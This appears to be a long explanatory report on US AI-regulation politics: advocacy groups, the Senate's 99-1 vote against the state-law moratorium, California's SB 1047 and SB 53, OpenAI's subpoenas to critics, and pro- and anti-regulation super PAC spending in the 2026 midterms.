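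Many people with the right skills work in industry, which complicates limits on the revolving door. A waiting period before officials can join a company gives them less reason to please a future employer. But a long one could deter the engineers an agency most needs, especially if they can earn far more elsewhere. Wei and colleagues suggest better salaries and working conditions for regulators, and training for government ethics offices, which often know too little about AI to recognise a conflict of interest.

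Funded participation would pay civil society groups or members of the public to take part. The groups that already comment supply plenty of evidence, so they may need earlier access more than help with writing. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the period before a proposal is drafted might be the most important. However, a government choosing whom to fund might favour groups that agree with it. Published criteria and a funding body independent of the regulator would reduce that risk. For individuals, Aaronson and Moreno recommend wider advertising, online town halls and more responsive officials.

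*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes a larger change, in which private regulators would oversee AI companies under government supervision. The government might then have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and could draw on several sources of expertise. But the private regulators would sell their services to the companies they oversaw, and the paper acknowledges that they might help those companies cheat on the government's goals.

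Illinois will face a milder form of the same problem when developers start hiring their own auditors in 2028. The state could avoid much of it by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on all large developers.

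## What civil society and public campaigns do

Companies that want to influence a frontier AI law have lobbyists, engineers and money. Their critics usually have to offer officials something else, such as independent advice, public attention or evidence that voters care. Public advocacy is an open effort to change policy by persuading or mobilising the public or officials. Charities, unions and trade associations all do it. A company's private dinner with a senator is lobbying but not public advocacy, because nobody outside the room can answer the arguments.

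### Kinds of advocates and who pays them

| Kind | Example | What it wants | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group | Encode, a youth-led non-profit | Transparency rules for developers, protection for children | Foundations and other donors |
| Expert group | Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Donors, above all Vitalik Buterin, who gave cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars in 2021 |
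| Expert group that also organises the public | ControlAI | Binding rules against superintelligence | Donors, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Mass-membership group | Teamsters, a union | Human operators in self-driving trucks, freedom for states to regulate AI | Members' dues |
| Child-safety group | Common Sense Media | Limits on chatbots for children | Donors, foundations and companies that license its ratings |
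| Protest movement | PauseAI | A treaty to pause training of the most powerful models | Donations, with much of the work done by volunteers |
| Employee campaign | "A Right to Warn", a 2024 letter by current and former staff of AI companies | Freedom to criticise employers and report dangers | Needs little money |
| Industry-funded group | American Edge Project | One national set of AI rules | Meta and other backers |

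These kinds overlap. Encode, for example, began as a student movement and now helps to write bills. But each kind has a different claim to an official's attention. Teamsters members elect their leaders, so the union can say it speaks for them. The Future of Life Institute can't claim to speak for the public, so its advice deserves weight only if it is good. A protest by 50 people is little evidence of majority opinion, but it shows that those 50 care enough to spend an afternoon protesting.

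Industry money doesn't make advocacy dishonest. In May 2026, the technology trade group CCIA openly asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, and he signed it anyway, as Broadband Breakfast reports.

In astroturfing, an undisclosed interest pays for and directs advocacy that appears to come from citizens. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that broadband companies had funded a campaign that sent federal regulators more than 8.5 million fake comments against net neutrality, many in the names of real people without their consent.

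Charges of astroturfing can be hard to judge, as with Humans First, a campaign for stricter AI rules. In May 2026 it published a letter from more than 60 allies of President Trump. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces the campaign to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. A defender told the paper that those calling the campaign's members grifters were the real grifters. At one of the campaign's events, Spitfire News found three speakers with backgrounds in left-wing organising and, in a back corner, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's podcast. The alliance is strange, but a charge of astroturfing would need evidence that a hidden funder controls the campaign.

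### Five ways a campaign can change policy

A campaign can set the agenda by getting officials to spend time on a problem they would otherwise have ignored, but people with better access to those officials can still win the argument. The Humans First letter asked Trump to have the government vet powerful models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that even administration officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval. Days later, Trump pulled out of signing an AI executive order that many in Washington had considered settled, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

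Groups also supply expertise and help write legislation. In California, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside organisation that proposes the bill to a legislator and helps to write and promote it. Legislators have small staffs, so an advocacy or industry group that brings a workable text saves them months of work.

Legislators also want to know whether voters care. During the 2025 fight over freezing state AI laws, the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans oppose the AI regulation moratorium by a 3 to 1 margin* reported that 55% of 763 voters opposed the freeze, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. The institute itself opposed the freeze. Phone calls from constituents are better evidence of how much voters care about an issue than a poll like this.

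Civil society groups can help enforce a law by checking whether companies comply with it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI disputed this. The group could make the allegation only because SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and an understaffed state office might never have compared the release with the framework.

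Finally, radical groups can increase support for moderate ones. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports experiments on animal rights and climate change in which support for a moderate group rose when people also read about a group with radical tactics, but not when that group had only a radical agenda. PauseAI has a radical demand but mostly lawful, peaceful tactics, so the finding is only weak evidence that it helps groups that ask for audits. Still, the range of respectable demands has widened. Lau and colleagues report that after the November 2026 midterms, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

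### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

The proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws began in the House of Representatives, with support from the White House and Republican leaders in both chambers. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* finds that opposition picked up only after May 22, 2025, when the House passed the budget bill containing the freeze.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz had to connect the freeze to the budget, because the Byrd Rule keeps unrelated matters out of budget bills that need only a simple majority. He did it by tying broadband grants to states' restraint on AI. His opponents could now also argue that the freeze threatened rural internet, which gave senators with no opinion about AI a reason to worry. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), groups warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion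 programme, not only of the $500 million set aside for AI.

The AI moratorium drew objections from very different people. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Democratic account, lists among the opponents 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. StateScoop reports that more than 260 state legislators signed a letter opposing it. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), the Alliance for Secure AI planned advertisements on conservative channels to remind viewers that Cruz himself had once warned about AI "going rogue". Parents whose children had died after harm online also wrote to Congress.

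In the last weekend of June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the freeze's loudest Republican critic. It cut the freeze to five years and exempted some laws, including those that protected children and musicians. But the exemptions didn't cover any law that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* reports that 130 organisations wrote to point out that this condition could still block child-safety laws. Cruz wouldn't remove the phrase, and Blackburn withdrew. She joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to delete the freeze, and after 4 a.m. on July 1, Cruz and every other senator except Thom Tillis voted for it.

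The margin gives a poor idea of how close the contest had been. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats, who were united against the freeze, held 47. Deleting it took 51 votes, so the opponents needed

51 − 47 = 4

Once opponents of the freeze on state AI regulation clearly had the Republican votes they needed, the other 49 Republicans had little reason to defend a lost and unpopular cause. Cruz claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, 2025). He had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media and an opponent of the freeze, also thought that it had looked likely to survive just hours before the vote.

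The freeze might have failed even without a campaign. Governors and attorneys general, who are officials rather than civil society, had their own reasons to defend state power. Trump never took a specific public position, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), so Republicans could vote against the freeze without defying him. But advocacy may be part of why he took no specific position. The conservative activist Mike Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral (*How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025).

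The strongest evidence that the campaign had an effect is the order of events at the end. IAPP's analysis concludes that Blackburn's reversal "appears to have been sparked" by the letter from 130 organisations, which identified a specific flaw in a text that was only days old. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* relays Grace Chong's rival claim that Bannon's programme persuaded Blackburn, but Chong works for the programme. Both accounts credit some form of public advocacy. Without it, the Senate could well have passed the five-year version, though four Republicans might have rebelled anyway.

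Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws five months after the victory, but the vote had left him without the statute he needed to override them.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's frontier AI law took two attempts to pass. The first was SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm, and to be able to switch off models under their control.

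The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In their response, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors promised to keep working on legislation. Newsom asked a group of experts to study the subject.

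Wiener's next bill, SB 53, started small. In its early form it protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. The California Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0. The experts published their report in June 2025, and Wiener then added transparency duties for developers, in line with its recommendations. Now there was opposition. By September, according to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments made to meet it had:

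- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- taken away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers;
- kept companies' assessments of risks from internal use out of public view.

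The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

Newsom and the campaigners explain SB 53 differently. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a response to the experts' report. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) calls it the end of a "multi-year campaign of advocacy". These accounts can both be right, because Newsom commissioned the report after his veto of SB 1047, and that bill would not have existed without people pushing for it. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53, alongside a newer group, the Secure AI Project. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that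 more than 20 technology and youth-safety groups wrote to Newsom in support, with Encode as one of the main organisers.

Newsom's veto message explains little about why the second bill, SB 53, succeeded. He had criticised the first bill for singling out large models by the computation used to train them, and SB 53 does the same. The bills differed more in what they required of developers. Without the campaign, California would probably have had no frontier law in 2025, but the campaign's opponents had more influence than its sponsors over how strict that law was.

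A demand that fails in one state can still be adopted in another. Illinois adopted annual audits in July 2026, after California had dropped them. The Illinois audits start two years earlier than California's would have.

### Open letters

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

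In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published an earlier statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, but none of them signed the call for a prohibition. A company commits to very little by agreeing that a problem matters, so a precise demand is a better way to find out who supports action.

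No government has adopted the prohibition the statement calls for. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a similar aim, but that doesn't show that the statement led to it. The statement's most visible effect so far is that people from different parties have publicly supported it together, so politicians can no longer dismiss the demand as belonging to one party.

Letters from employees have a different kind of authority, because the signatories know the technology and depend on the companies they criticise. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Like other voluntary commitments, this promise could be withdrawn, and Google withdrew it in 2025. The "Right to Warn" letter of 2024 asked for protection for people who raise concerns about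 risks, and SB 53 later wrote a narrow form of that protection into law.

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* brought employees into the dispute over how fast development should go. Employees can pressure a developer directly because it would struggle to replace its best researchers. But as of December 2026, no American law limited the pace of frontier development, so any restraint employees win this way still depends on the company's consent.

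### Whether warnings about AI persuade people

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports attendees' estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it.

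That jump looks larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys. Of those 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title. Some may have felt they were expected to give a higher number, even in an anonymous poll. Soares was the speaker and also co-wrote the study. Estimates rose by 12 points on average among the 15 people who knew a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, but ten is too few to conclude much about experts.

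Randomised experiments give firmer evidence of smaller effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some people read five headlines about existential risk, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% and 6% of the scale's length. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

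A more personal message may have more effect. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own life under some policy future, with an AI system suggesting details. One experiment was about cuts to science funding and the other about attacks on satellites. In both, writing the story made the problem feel closer than an expert's ready-made story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ). Support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Feeling closer to a problem therefore doesn't reliably increase support for a policy, and neither experiment was about AI risk.

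None of this shows that a persuaded person later calls a legislator or changes a vote. The campaign against the freeze relied on people who were already angry about children's safety or technology companies. Mobilising them may be easier than convincing strangers that AI could end the world.

### What earlier technology movements achieved

Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compares movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. All opposed the same technology, but their results varied with the political system. France's centralised state largely ignored its protesters. American protesters could use courts, hearings and local regulators to delay reactors and make them more expensive, but the government was too fragmented to settle on a new energy policy.

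The US record on AI looks similar. Campaigners helped block a federal freeze within weeks, but no campaign has got a federal frontier AI law through Congress. A system with many veto points favours whoever wants to block a measure, including companies that want to block a regulation.

Success doesn't prove that a movement was right. Germany's anti-nuclear movement eventually got the phase-out it wanted. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* that it cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because coal replaced much of the lost power and the added pollution killed people. People who lived near a reactor could picture an accident more easily than deaths from coal smoke. A long pause in AI development could also cause harms that are hard to see.

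### Money, alarm and who speaks for whom

A few donors pay for much of the advocacy on AI risk. Besides Buterin and Tallinn, they include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. By choosing what to fund, these donors decide which ideas have full-time staff. A letter signed by ten groups is weaker evidence of broad support if the groups share a funder.

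The objection to concentrated funding is weaker against the 2025 coalition, which included Heritage and the Teamsters, than against groups that work only on catastrophic risk. Concentrated money on the industry's side doesn't excuse it among advocates. One useful test is whether a funder would profit if the campaign won. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn's money helps ControlAI promote a ban on superintelligence, which would probably reduce the value of that investment. A transparency law that suited Anthropic better than its rivals would deserve more suspicion.

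Civil society groups need legislators to agree to the rules they propose, and voters can remove those legislators. The fact that nobody elected the groups would be a serious objection if they made the rules themselves.

Critics also accuse campaigners of alarmism. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive, and replies that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This principle from risk management is a good reason to investigate an unlikely catastrophe, but it doesn't justify presenting one as certain. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or similar disempowerment, which is alarming but far from certain. Rules on testing and incident reports make sense at 5%, so campaigners for those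 rules gain little by claiming a higher probability.

A related criticism holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that for this to be true, such talk must change what people or lawmakers focus on, and the change must reduce attention to present harms. It concludes that the claim is largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems has held steady or grown.

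In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, individual participants worried more about present harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But in the second study, people who read existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. The difference did not recur in the larger third study.

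Institutions could still behave differently from survey respondents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to limited funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A foundation that spends a million dollars on preventing extinction can't spend the same money on fighting discriminatory hiring software. Legislatures seem less constrained, since California passed a law on companion chatbots within weeks of SB 53. In the fight over the freeze, people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe both needed states to keep the power to legislate.

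### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 the funding of advocacy groups became an issue in a lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to restructure itself. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the rival xAI, had brought the suit. OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised the company, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project.

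In October, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for, among other things, private communications about SB 53. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described a similarly broad demand, which covered the journalists and officials his group had talked to about the restructuring.

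OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had chosen to take part in the case by filing a brief on Musk's side. He thought it was fair to ask who was behind the group and whether Musk was involved, and he described subpoenas as an ordinary part of litigation. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, was uncomfortable and wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

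Kwon's point about funding is reasonable. If a rival secretly paid citizens' groups to attack OpenAI, that would be astroturfing, and a court is a proper place to look for evidence of it. But a request for records of payments from Musk and contacts with him would have answered that question. Messages about a state bill had little to do with the restructuring. A small charity also has to pay lawyers to respond, whether or not anyone meant to frighten it. Groups that publish their donors in advance give opponents less excuse to ask, and the American Edge Project should do so just as much as Encode should.

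## Election spending for and against AI regulation

Some groups spend money on elections to influence who holds office, rather than trying to change what officials and voters think about AI, as Encode and the American Edge Project do. Their campaigns often don't mention AI. Before the November 2026 midterms, Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict AI regulation, funded an advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. It also funded one calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Its rival Public First, which supports stricter rules, also appealed to Trump's supporters in some places and his critics in others.

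Election spending is hard to classify as public advocacy when the advertisements it pays for don't mention AI. Like an open letter, these advertisements try to persuade people in public, but they give people no argument about AI to answer. A voter who likes an advertisement's message about Trump may help decide a dispute over AI law that she has never heard of.

### How the money travels

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit named after a section of the tax code, does not have to name its donors. When such a non-profit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the non-profit as the donor, and the non-profit's own donors usually remain undisclosed.

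Both AI networks have a separate super PAC for each party, an arrangement The Intercept (2026) also found in the cryptocurrency industry. Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which supports or attacks Democrats, and to American Mission, which supports Republicans. This division is useful because a New York Democrat who sees a Think Big advertisement is unlikely to realise that the same donors are promoting a "MAGA warrior" in Texas.

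### What each network raised and spent

Leading the Future wants a single light-touch federal framework that would override state AI laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its non-profit, Public First Action, "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", according to an Anthropic statement that WYSU (2026) quotes.

Published totals differ widely because they count different things. According to NOTUS (2026), Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, a sum that included affiliated super PACs and non-profits. But Leading the Future (2026) reported only $50.3 million to the FEC for its main super PAC from August 15 to December 31. Koltai attributes the $125 million to FEC filings, which do not support it. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026), a tracker of FEC data, shows $75.5 million by the end of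 March, and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* shows almost the same sum in November. The rest of the $125 million may be in non-profits, or in pledges that donors had not yet paid.

The table uses filings where available and leaves out transfers within a network to avoid counting the same money twice. Citation Needed's combined total of $80.8 million seems to include one such transfer, since Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that all but about $500,000 of Think Big's money came from Leading the Future. The figures for Public First combine those in Citation Needed's *Public First* with those in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The networks' own fundraising claims appear in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

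| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PACs for Democrats and Republicans | Think Big; American Mission | Jobs and Democracy; Defending Our Values |
| Non-profit that need not name donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million | Over $80 million |
| Raised by its super PACs, from filings | About $76 million | About $30 million |
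| Spent for or against federal candidates, from filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Total spending that NDTV Profit reports | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own account |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Public First's filings account for less than half of the $63 million. Public First also gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, it gave another $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, who won a House seat. About half the total is still unexplained, though polling and issue advertising may account for it.

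A third group, Guardrails Alliance, is much smaller and opposes candidates whom the AI industry supports. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that the group spent over $1 million against each of two candidates who lost, California congressman Jimmy Gomez and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican whom American Mission supported.

None of these totals includes all the political money from people with a stake in AI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, put more than $445 million into the elections, according to NDTV Profit. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Less than half of that went to Leading the Future.

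### Company money and personal money

Andreessen and Horowitz each gave the super PAC Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The Brockmans' donations were personal, though people often describe them as OpenAI's. Transformer's list of the super PAC's top donors includes no gift from OpenAI. Many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's support for the network.

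Donations by Anthropic employees have also been attributed to the company. Citation Needed lists $3,154,900 from "Anthropic PBC" to Public First's super PACs, but the entry consists of gifts from six employees, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Such entries can arise because trackers group donors by employer, as Transformer's does, according to its *About This Tracker*.

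Anthropic gave $40 million of company money to the non-profit Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company barred the use of its money on elections. Meta put $45 million of company money into the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC that fights state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

Anthropic's restriction on election spending may have had little effect. Suppose a non-profit has a $40 million gift that it can't spend on elections and another $40 million that it can spend on anything. If it wants to spend $40 million on research, lobbying and issue advertising, the restricted gift pays for all of that, leaving the other $40 million for elections. The restriction matters only if the group would otherwise have spent less than $40 million on work other than elections.

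### Why a high win rate proves little

Leading the Future's 41 wins out of 48 sound impressive, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. Imagine that 40 of the 48 were running where their party wins 95% of the time, and the other eight were in even contests. Without any help from the network, the expected number of winners would be

40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42.

The real odds are unknown, but the example shows how a network can have a high success rate without changing any results. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Public First's 10 wins out of 17 don't show that its money was less effective, since it may have chosen harder races.

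A seat that is safe in November can still have a close primary, where outside money could decide who holds it for years. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Leading the Future chose reliably Republican districts with contested primaries for this reason. Primary spending has also had mixed results. Think Big spent $1.14 million on Melissa Bean, who won her Illinois primary, and $1.43 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his.

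The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, and Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million for him. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that he came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's advertisements may have helped keep a prominent advocate of regulation out of Congress, but the district did not choose an opponent of regulation.

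After the victory in the Bores race, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million amid the protests from OpenAI's staff. If the race caused him to withdraw it, the race cost the network three times as much in lost donations as the network had spent on it. At the end of June, Public First Action claimed to have raised $20 million in ten days.

In South Carolina, the network spent $5.2 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname suggests that Andrews thought an association with data centers would hurt Graham. But Democrats also won in Texas and other places where they usually lose, so it is unclear how much of Graham's loss was due to a backlash against AI money rather than the national swing.

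Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who came out in favour of state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose. McAdams, who won with $1.13 million of the group's support, wants "federal guardrails".

### When a threat is enough

Spending figures can also leave out the most successful kind of influence. If legislators drop a bill because they fear an expensive campaign against them, the network gets the result it wanted without paying for the campaign.

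Suppose a network can afford two attacks of $8 million each, and 50 legislators are considering strict AI bills. If all 50 go ahead, each has a 4% chance of being attacked. If 48 back down, the network can attack both of the others. A legislator therefore has the most reason to back down when she expects her colleagues to do so. According to Stan, Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

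Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the industry, told WIRED that the network had set out to "intimidate" lawmakers, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. In Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), the network describes its purpose as building a "deep bench of pro-innovation champions". The record since June doesn't show a general retreat by lawmakers. In July, Governor Pritzker signed Illinois' audit law, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. But the FRONTIER Act also offered the industry preemption, and there is no way to count the bills that legislators were too afraid to write. Researchers could learn more by checking whether legislators facing difficult primaries became less willing to sponsor AI bills after Bores lost.

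The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. That threshold helps a group that only wants to block federal rules, since a few friendly senators can be enough to stop a bill. But Leading the Future also wants Congress to override state laws, and a bill to do that would usually need 60 votes too.

### Whether the two sides' money balances out

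Defenders of Public First argue that if only opponents of regulation spend heavily, a legislator who writes a strict law risks her seat and can expect no help. Spending by supporters of regulation, they say, reduces that risk and lets her judge the bill on its merits. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its February donation, saying that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing regulation and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines".

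Bores lost even though outside groups spent nearly twice as much supporting him as opposing him, so such support doesn't reliably protect legislators. It may still have encouraged others, who now know that a network will spend $15 million to defend one of them.

Critics reply that this is a contest between two groups of wealthy people in the same industry, and that the public has no part in it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors, and argues that money on this scale drowns out everyone else. Neither network supports the long pause in AI development that some voters want.

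Political spending does not always outweigh public opinion on issues that voters notice. Voters restricted data centres in nearly every place that held a vote, and Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear voters more than pro-AI spending. Spending is more likely to outweigh public opinion on technical provisions such as section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, which donors follow closely but few voters will read.

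The Campaign Legal Center recommends stricter disclosure, better enforcement of the rule against coordination, and an end to unlimited election spending. Congress could require stricter disclosure by ordinary law, but ending unlimited spending would require a constitutional amendment or the Supreme Court to reverse its decisions.

### Hidden vendors, donors and sponsors

In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint with the FEC accusing Think Big and American Mission of unlawfully concealing whom they paid. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the complaint alleges that each sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations, over $10 million in total. Both corporations registered on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centres as their official locations.

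Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists $124,722 in payments to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, of Sparks, Nevada, for digital advertising about Bores, but does not identify who designed the advertisements or sold the space. Those names matter because a firm that works for both a super PAC and a candidate could help them coordinate illegally. Super PACs don't usually have to list a genuine contractor's own suppliers, so the complaint depends largely on whether the Delaware companies do real work or just pass the money on.

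Public First is less open about its donors than its rival is. Public First Action has given its three super PACs $24.3 million, according to Koltai's figures. If the group kept Anthropic's money out of elections as promised, all of that $24.3 million came from donors it hasn't named. When the sum was still about $5.5 million, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* called it ironic that a group campaigning for transparency from AI companies hides its own funders. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is standard, but it means voters can't check whether a donor would profit from the rules the group supports.

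Public First Action also gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, which spent $1 million supporting Manny Rutinel in a Colorado primary and $1 million attacking his opponent. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed the gift after Rutinel had won. Public First said that Latino Victory Fund had chosen the advertisements itself. The transfer was legal, but voters saw a Latino organisation's name and could not have known that an AI group had provided money.

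Late spending creates a similar gap. Building the Future, a new super PAC in Leading the Future's network, began advertising for Graham in mid-October. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) shows $2.51 million in spending by the super PAC but no receipts, because the latest fundraising data end on September 30.

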